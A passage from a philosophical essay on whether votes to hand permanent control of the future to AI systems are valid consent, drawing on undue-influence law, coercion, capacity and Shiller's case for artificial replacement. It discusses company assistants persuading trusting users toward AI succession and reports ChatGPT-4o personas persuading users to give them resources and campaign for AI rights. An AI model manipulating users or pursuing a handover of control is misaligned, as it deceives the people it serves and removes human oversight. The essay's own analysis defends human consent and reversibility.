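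1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because their relationship and ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

The other party must then produce evidence that he behaved fairly, and the worse the transaction was for the person who consented, the better his explanation has to be. In a Victorian case, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to put up their inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The children won, despite having no direct evidence of pressure, because he offered no explanation and didn't come to court.

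Both conditions are necessary for the presumption. Judges assume that parents have influence over their children, and doctors over their patients, but Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every birthday present. He also thought a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't ordinarily call for an explanation, because the couple's fortunes are linked.

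Independent advice can help to rebut the presumption. A solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language what she could lose, and make clear that the choice is hers. The solicitor need not approve of the transaction, and the wife may go ahead with an unwise one for her own reasons. But a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed her from that influence.

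In the referendum, the company behind the assistant is in the husband's position. The citizen has confided in the assistant for a year, and a permanent transfer of control over the future is about as large a gift as anyone could make. If the company or its systems would receive that control, the company should have to explain how it got the citizen's consent. It could show, for instance, that the assistant had no instructions to favour succession, that it described the critics' arguments fairly, or that the citizen had talked to people with no stake in the result. This burden is reasonable because the company probably holds much of the evidence.

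The neighbour could not show that this particular citizen would have voted differently without the assistant. But according to *Undue Influence* (2002), a commentary on *Etridge*, the Court of Appeal later held that a complainant doesn't have to prove that she would have refused without the influence.

The analogy is limited because *Etridge* concerned private transactions, in which the person complaining was usually the one under the influence. Here the citizen isn't complaining, so the neighbour can't use the doctrine to cancel the citizen's ballot. The doctrine is better suited to showing what a company must do before it relies on people's consent.

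It may also be unclear who gains. If succession meant extinction, the company's shareholders would die with everyone else, though the company might earn a lot beforehand. The gain is much clearer if a handover leaves the company's systems in charge. If AI systems have interests of their own, an assistant that recommends succession has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to the group that would benefit.

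### The same rule for either answer

The citizen may object that the rule is biased against a yes vote. It requires an explanation for a yes vote but not for a no vote, and its test for what needs explaining is whether the vote fits what Lord Justice Lindley called the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". Evolution and culture supplied those motives, including the wish to survive, so the rule seems to exempt that wish indirectly.

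This objection has some force, because people who live among enthusiasts for succession might find a yes vote ordinary, and judges can have a narrow idea of what is ordinary. But the standard only determines who must provide evidence. If a company persuaded the citizen openly, it can rebut the presumption, and the consent then stands, however strange other people find it. A refusal needs no explanation, whatever was asked, because it transfers nothing. This is true of a woman who refuses to guarantee her husband's debts and of one who refuses to leave her money to a charity for the preservation of the species.

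The rule can also count against votes for human control. Suppose a ballot measure proposed keeping humans in charge by giving one company a permanent monopoly on powerful AI, and that company's assistant had spent a year recommending it. Voters who trusted the assistant and voted yes would be making an enormous gift to the party that advised them, so the company would have to explain itself just as the maker of a pro-succession assistant would.

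### Pressure from someone else

In *Etridge*, the husband exerted the influence but the bank received the guarantee. Similarly, one company's chatbot might persuade voters to hand control to an AI that another company built.

Under the traditional rule, the wife could escape her promise only if the bank knew about her husband's conduct. In the 1990s the House of Lords extended this to cases where the bank ought to have known. In *Etridge* it held that whenever one person guarantees another's debts for non-commercial reasons, the bank must take reasonable steps to make the risks clear to the guarantor. The bank doesn't have to find out whether the husband bullied his wife. Lord Nicholls thought such questioning would be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive, and would outrage many wives. Voters would probably feel the same about officials who wanted to read their conversations. Referendum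 organisers could still offer every voter advice from somebody with no stake in the result, without asking how anyone meant to vote.

*Consent Under Pressure* (Millum 2013) argues that a third party's threat invalidates consent if the threat is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. Millum starts from the common view that the pressure of natural misfortune doesn't invalidate consent. A patient with appendicitis may feel that she has no choice, but the surgeon may still operate if she agrees. Now suppose a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gives a stranger $500, and the stranger accepts it. If she escapes and asks for the money back while the stranger still has it, he ought to return it, although he threatened nobody. Her consent was invalid because the man who threatened her decided what she did with her money, and he had no authority over it.

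This gives the neighbour a better answer about evolution than the theories of autonomy did. The fear of death may leave a person with as little choice as a threat would, but it doesn't put anyone else in charge of the decision. On Millum's view, a person who agrees to a handover because an asteroid is coming gives valid consent. The consent is invalid if they agree because a foreign government threatens to release a dangerous AI if the vote is no, even if those who would receive control had nothing to do with the threat.

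Other philosophers disagree about such cases. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, takes a man's consent to be valid when he hires a bodyguard because somebody else is threatening him, so the man owes the bodyguard his fee. Voters who gave control to a trustworthy AI to protect themselves from a rogue one might be in the same position, unless the makers of the trustworthy AI had also released the rogue one. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, thinks consent can be valid if the recipient offers every option it has a duty to offer and no option it has a duty not to offer. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* (2022), argues that validity depends on how the recipient behaved, while *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) argues that such consent can be partly valid.

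Millum allows that a recipient may sometimes act on invalid consent. In one of his examples, a woman asks a tattooist for a tattoo because someone will beat her if she doesn't get one, and the tattooist can't prevent the beating in any other way. He may go ahead, because that is what the two of them would reasonably decide together. But Millum thinks recipients who suspect coercion have a duty to find out more. A company that expected to take control of the future could not plausibly claim that finding out was too much trouble.

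### Advisers with nothing to gain and advisers on the other side

Suppose a programmer writes an assistant, gives it away and dies. No company is behind the assistant, and it would have no place in the civilisation that replaced ours. If it argues openly for succession, the beneficiary test gives no reason to suspect a citizen's consent. But the consent may be invalid if the assistant lies about what succession would involve, even though nobody gains. Lord Nicholls treated inaccurate explanations of a transaction as more serious than natural exaggeration, and he said that undue influence can exist even where the transaction doesn't harm the person influenced. An adviser's gain is therefore a reason to ask the adviser for an explanation before anyone has proved a wrong, but it isn't what makes the influence wrongful.

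Suppose the neighbour has also spent a year with an assistant, one whose makers trained it to praise human control because this reassures customers and regulators. The neighbour trusts it as much as the citizen trusts theirs, and the company gains from its reputation for caution. The presumption doesn't arise, because a no vote gives the company nothing and many people would have voted no anyway. But the neighbour can't claim that the no vote is beyond question, because the tests of evidence and autonomy apply equally to both assistants.

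A political movement might similarly win seats and donations by telling people that machines are about to replace them. Some exaggeration is to be expected, and Lord Nicholls allowed husbands a degree of hyperbole about their businesses, but lies are a different matter, whichever side tells them. If a lonely supporter who trusts the movement's leader signs her house over to him, a court should presume undue influence, as it should if she had given the house to a society for hastening AI succession. If she only votes against succession, the leader may have wronged her by lying, but she has given him nothing to return.

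The neighbour's parents, teachers and government are interested parties too. They instilled much of the neighbour's wish for humanity to continue, and a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has its own reasons for teaching children to care about future generations. But voting no gives none of them any new power. If the neighbour instead voted, for the sake of humanity's survival, to let the government decide permanently who must have children, that would call for an explanation, because the vote would give power to a party that had influenced it.

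## What follows if both preferences are discounted

Suppose the citizen convinces everyone that the assistant spoiled the wish for AI succession, that evolution and culture spoiled the wish to survive, and that both wishes deserve the same discount. The referendum would not necessarily then be a tie that a coin toss could fairly settle.

The effect of an equal discount depends on what the votes were for. If officials were adding up preferences, halving the weight of every ballot would change nothing, because 51 half-votes still beat 49, and reducing every ballot to nothing would produce a tie at zero. If they were using the ballots as evidence of whether succession is good, discounting them entirely would leave only the reasons they had before the vote. But a yes vote is also meant to give permission, and someone who asks for permission and gets no valid answer doesn't have it.

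### A patient who is afraid of being cut

A surgeon tells a woman that she would be better off without her gallbladder. She understands the risks either way and refuses because she can't bear the thought of being cut open. The surgeon points out that natural selection gave her this fear, and that she would feel it whether or not the operation would help her. She agrees with all of this, but he is still not permitted to operate.

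The patient had a claim against being cut open before the surgeon asked, and only her consent could remove it. Her refusal didn't create that claim, so if he convinces himself that her "no" counts for nothing, he still may not operate. The same would be true if he had got a "yes" by lying, because void consent doesn't remove the claim.

In *Contentment is not consent* (2026), the legal scholar Craig Wells writes, "Dissent is not the mirror of consent." Consent changes what other people may do, so the person giving it must be able to understand what they are agreeing to. A refusal doesn't change what others may do, and Wells thinks it needs no such ability. He was criticising a 2026 UK Supreme Court decision that people who can't make decisions about their care may still consent to confinement by showing that they are content. Wells objects that a resident may love the garden and the staff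 without knowing about the locked door. Likewise, a citizen who is fond of the assistant may have thought very little about what "permanent" means. But the court also let such residents withhold consent by showing that they are unhappy, so Wells and the court disagree much less about refusals.

But doctors don't treat every refusal as final. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on whether patients need greater mental abilities to make riskier decisions, 22 of which supported this requirement. On that view, a patient who refuses a life-saving operation may have to pass a stricter test than one who accepts it. Critics object that the same patient could then be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it, which many of them find incoherent. Some defenders accept this result, while others say that a dangerous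 refusal is only a reason to check the patient's abilities more carefully.

When a patient fails the test, other people decide on the basis of her interests. A successionist could propose the same for humanity, arguing that if evolution has compromised one voter's mind and an assistant has compromised the other's, perhaps somebody else should decide.

But the origin of a wish doesn't show that a person can't decide. According to *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, doctors look at whether patients understand the information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason their way to a conclusion and can express a choice. A woman too terrified to take in what the surgeon is saying might fail, but one who takes it all in and is still frightened should pass, wherever the fear came from. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* describes cases in which judges were less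 tolerant and inferred that patients, including some with anorexia, lacked capacity because refusing food seemed irrational. But Wells also describes a man who lacked capacity and refused an amputation, partly out of religious conviction. The judge respected his wishes and said that nobody should dismiss his beliefs as products of his illness.

It is also unclear who could act as humanity's guardian. If having evolved wishes made people incapable of deciding, it would disqualify the engineers and investors who favour succession along with everyone else. An AI might be the only candidate left, but letting it decide whether to take control would already give it control.

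### What the claims cover

If neither set of votes counts, people keep whatever claims they had before the referendum. They can object to anyone killing them, sterilising them or, more controversially, placing them under a government they can never remove.

These claims belong to individual people. A successionist can reasonably say that humanity as such has no claim to continue, because nobody can wrong a species. The neighbour may refuse to give up having children, but can't require strangers to have them so that humans still exist in the year 3000. If everyone freely chose not to have children, that would violate nobody's claim. To show that something had still gone wrong, the neighbour would have to argue that extinction is bad without citing the wish to survive as evidence.

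A handover is different, because everyone would have to live under it, including people who voted no. A citizen who wants the handover loses much less if the vote fails than those people lose if it passes. The citizen can still choose not to have children, or take an AI's advice on every decision in their own life.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Someone might reply that consent is irrelevant because we owe the future to whoever would live best in it. Philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) comes close to this view, though he deliberately leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing".

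Shiller assumes people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that human minds have, including the ability to fall in love or enjoy a theorem. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our cruelty, our self-defeating desires and the decline of old age.

He then starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves through pollution that greatly harms later generations. Explaining why this is wrong is a well-known puzzle. A polluting economy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the damaged world would never have existed without the pollution. If their lives are worth living, the pollution hasn't made them worse off. So the wrong must consist in choosing a future whose inhabitants are worse off over one whose inhabitants are better off, rather than in making any particular person worse off.

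But then, Shiller argues, we have the same kind of reason to improve on the future we would otherwise have, if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle. Human lives are far from ideal, and the land, energy and materials that sustain them could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He concludes that once we can make such creatures, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave them the resources.

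Shiller considers the suggestion that we improve human beings instead, and answers that our bodies were not built for easy repair and will always need a lot of farmland. Some people value humanity because it adds to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that designed creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

Shiller recognises that some readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is false. They could deny that we can make conscious machines, or that we could ever know we had. They could look for something in human beings that nothing else could replace, or say that we owe future generations very little. He thinks this last view is extreme and that prizing humans for being natural is *ad hoc*.

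The weakest premise may be that the last humans would lose little. Shiller says that they need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants for company. But someone who badly wants grandchildren would lose a great deal, and the successionist can't dismiss that loss by saying that evolution produced the wish. The wish's origin may show that it is poor evidence of what is good, but going without grandchildren can still hurt, just as a broken leg hurts even though evolution produced the pain.

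Shiller also argues from origin. He finds it understandable that creatures attached to their own existence hesitate to accept his conclusion, but says such attachments lead to biases in favour of one's own sex, race or species, which we should try to set aside. This argument is open to Kahane's objection to Greene, because the concern for strangers on which Shiller's principle depends also has an origin.

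Even if Shiller is right about all of this, people's consent would still matter. He says that he isn't justifying replacement against the wishes of living people, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave us free to refuse. It might be good for a healthy woman to give a kidney to a stranger who would gain far more than she lost. But a surgeon who took the kidney while she was under anaesthetic for something else couldn't excuse himself by saying that natural selection had produced her reluctance. The stranger at least exists, whereas if nobody ever builds Shiller's artificial creatures, there will be no one who can complain of having missed out.

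### Whether this is only status quo bias

So far, things stay as they are whenever consent fails, and a successionist may suspect that this only reflects a preference for the familiar. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the service they had, and fewer than 6% of each group preferred the service the other group had.

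Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If both seem bad, they are claiming that its present level is better than any level nearby. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should be able to explain it. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence by safe means but would be horrified at lowering it.

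To run the test on AI succession, we need something that can go up or down, such as the share of important decisions that AI systems make. The neighbour thinks it would be bad for AI to make all of them, and passes the test if they also think that AI already makes too many. Bostrom and Ord say that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in the same way, because he opposes letting parents design their children and seems to think that parents already control too much. A neighbour who thinks that today's level is exactly right needs to explain why.

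But most opponents of succession needn't think this, because they can want somewhat more automation and still oppose giving AI everything for ever. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since it is no great coincidence if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its challenge.

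Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Nobody would put more poison in the water to prevent this. They infer that the treatment would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

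In a version about succession, an illness impairs everyone's judgement, and people put AI systems in charge so that public affairs run about as well as before. Decades later the illness passes, and people have to decide whether to take back control. Anyone who would leave the AIs in charge has reason to wonder whether their opposition today is just bias. Many people would probably want control back, or would first look at how well the AIs had governed. Both answers assume that people could still take back control, which the referendum would rule out.

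Neither test counts against the rule about consent. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the consequences of a change would be good, and leave open whether there are other limits on what we may do. Also, the rule doesn't always favour the status quo. If a man has been held captive for ten years, his captivity is the status quo, and his claim to freedom counts against it. If AIs had seized control last year without asking anyone, the rule would support the people who wanted control back.

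### Keeping the decision open

We can also object to a permanent transfer without mentioning where anyone's preferences came from. Suppose, for illustration, that a good succession is worth 100, a bad one is worth −100, and carrying on as we are is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that succession would be good.

- People who accept succession now can expect 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*).
- People who wait until they know, and then accept it only if it is good, can expect 100*p* minus the cost of waiting.

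So waiting is better whenever the loss from waiting is less than 100(1 − *p*), the expected loss from a bad succession. Even people who are 90% sure that succession would be good should wait if the loss from waiting is less than 10. If neither preference is evidence of what is good, most people should be much less sure than that, so they have more reason to wait.

This argument assumes that people will learn something in the meantime, and that if they vote no now they can still vote yes later. It therefore counts equally against a law permanently forbidding AI succession, which would also take the decision away from later people who may know more than we do. It also assumes that some outcomes are better than others, so it won't persuade someone who no longer believes that anything has value.

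We might learn whether the machines feel anything. Kulveit warns that nobody understands consciousness, meaning or value well enough to be sure what we would destroy by replacing humanity, and that we might lose everything of value for good. Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. If we replaced ourselves with machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

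Permanence is also a problem for consent. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is mostly about personal data, traditional ideas of consent assume that people know exactly what they are agreeing to, can foresee the results and can reverse the decision. Consent doesn't always require reversibility, since people can validly agree to an amputation, but an amputation happens once and government continues. Wells says that consent to a continuing state, such as confinement, must also continue, and that the person may withdraw it at any moment. If the same is true of government, nobody can consent today to AI rule in forty years' time without keeping some way to change their mind.

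### Who loses by waiting

Waiting has downsides too, which cautious people easily overlook. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a distant relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe might have foreseen some of the dangers but could hardly have foreseen music, literature or jokes. The benefits of succession may be just as hard for us to imagine.

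If people delay succession for a century, the artificial creatures who would have lived during that time will never exist. On views that limit our duties to those who exist or will exist whatever we do, the delay wrongs none of these creatures. Shiller would still count the delay as a loss, but he also thinks the case for replacement is stronger if the resulting utopia could last forever. If it would last even a million years, a century's delay would remove only 0.01% of it, so the more there is to gain from succession, the smaller the share lost to a delay.

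That is true only if the opportunity doesn't disappear. If the commenter who replied to Kulveit was right that people will soon find a way to destroy themselves, with or without AI, waiting might lose everything. But that would also be a reason to reduce the other dangers, or to prepare a successor that would take over only if we died out.

Some victims of delay might be real people, such as those who die of diseases that a powerful AI could have cured. Their deaths are a strong reason to build such an AI as soon as it is safe, but it is hard to see why a cure would require giving the AI permanent control.

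The AIs could also be victims. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the most important question about advanced AI systems is whether they are persons, not whether they can suffer. On this view, human dignity rests on the ability to reason, act morally and pursue one's own idea of a good life, and sufficiently advanced AIs would plausibly share it. If such AIs existed by the time of the referendum and people were keeping them as property, every year of delay would wrong them. Their refusals would deserve the same respect as the patient's, so someone who wanted to delete an AI person couldn't dismiss its objection on the grounds that training had produced it. But these AIs could claim freedom and perhaps a share in government, and people could grant both without giving up their own.

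### Children, ancestors and a wiser humanity

Several of the counterarguments in the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* are about legitimacy. Kulveit says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists deny them this. If we discount the wish to survive, this argument fails as evidence that succession would be bad, because evolution also strongly shaped what people want for their children. It works better as a point about consent, since it shows how many people have not agreed to succession.

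A successionist who shares Moravec's view of machines as descendants could answer that our children *will* inherit the future. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife" in which human-like lives continue after we die. This might satisfy someone who mainly hopes that somebody will be around to read their books, but it won't satisfy a parent who cares about the future of a particular child.

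Kulveit also says that people alive today have no right to make this decision for all the humans who might live in future, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here. Both points are weak if we treat both sides alike. If humans who may never exist have a claim to the future, it is hard to see why Shiller's artificial creatures don't have one too. Our ancestors' hopes for their descendants had the same origin as the neighbour's. Many of our ancestors also had firm views about religion and marriage that few people today feel bound to follow.

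His best argument is that a wiser humanity could decide later. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that we should work on this first. A handover that a far more capable humanity chose after long reflection would be very different from one that competitive pressure had pushed us into.

This argument gives us a reason to survive for now, because somebody has to be there to make the decision. It doesn't assume that succession is bad or that the wish to survive deserves any weight, so a citizen who expects to vote yes eventually could accept it.

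It is hard to say what counts as wiser. If the neighbour won't call people wise until they reject succession, the promise of a later decision means nothing. The same would be true if a company took growing trust in its products as a sign of wisdom. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, and says that some personas of ChatGPT-4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. So if a later generation voted yes after decades of talking to such systems, the vote wouldn't show that this generation had become wiser.

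A successionist might say that AIs will become wise before we do and should therefore make the decision. Perhaps they will, but people would have to be able to tell that they had. Until then, people can ask for advice from AIs and from advisers who have no stake in the answer, and keep the power to reject that advice.
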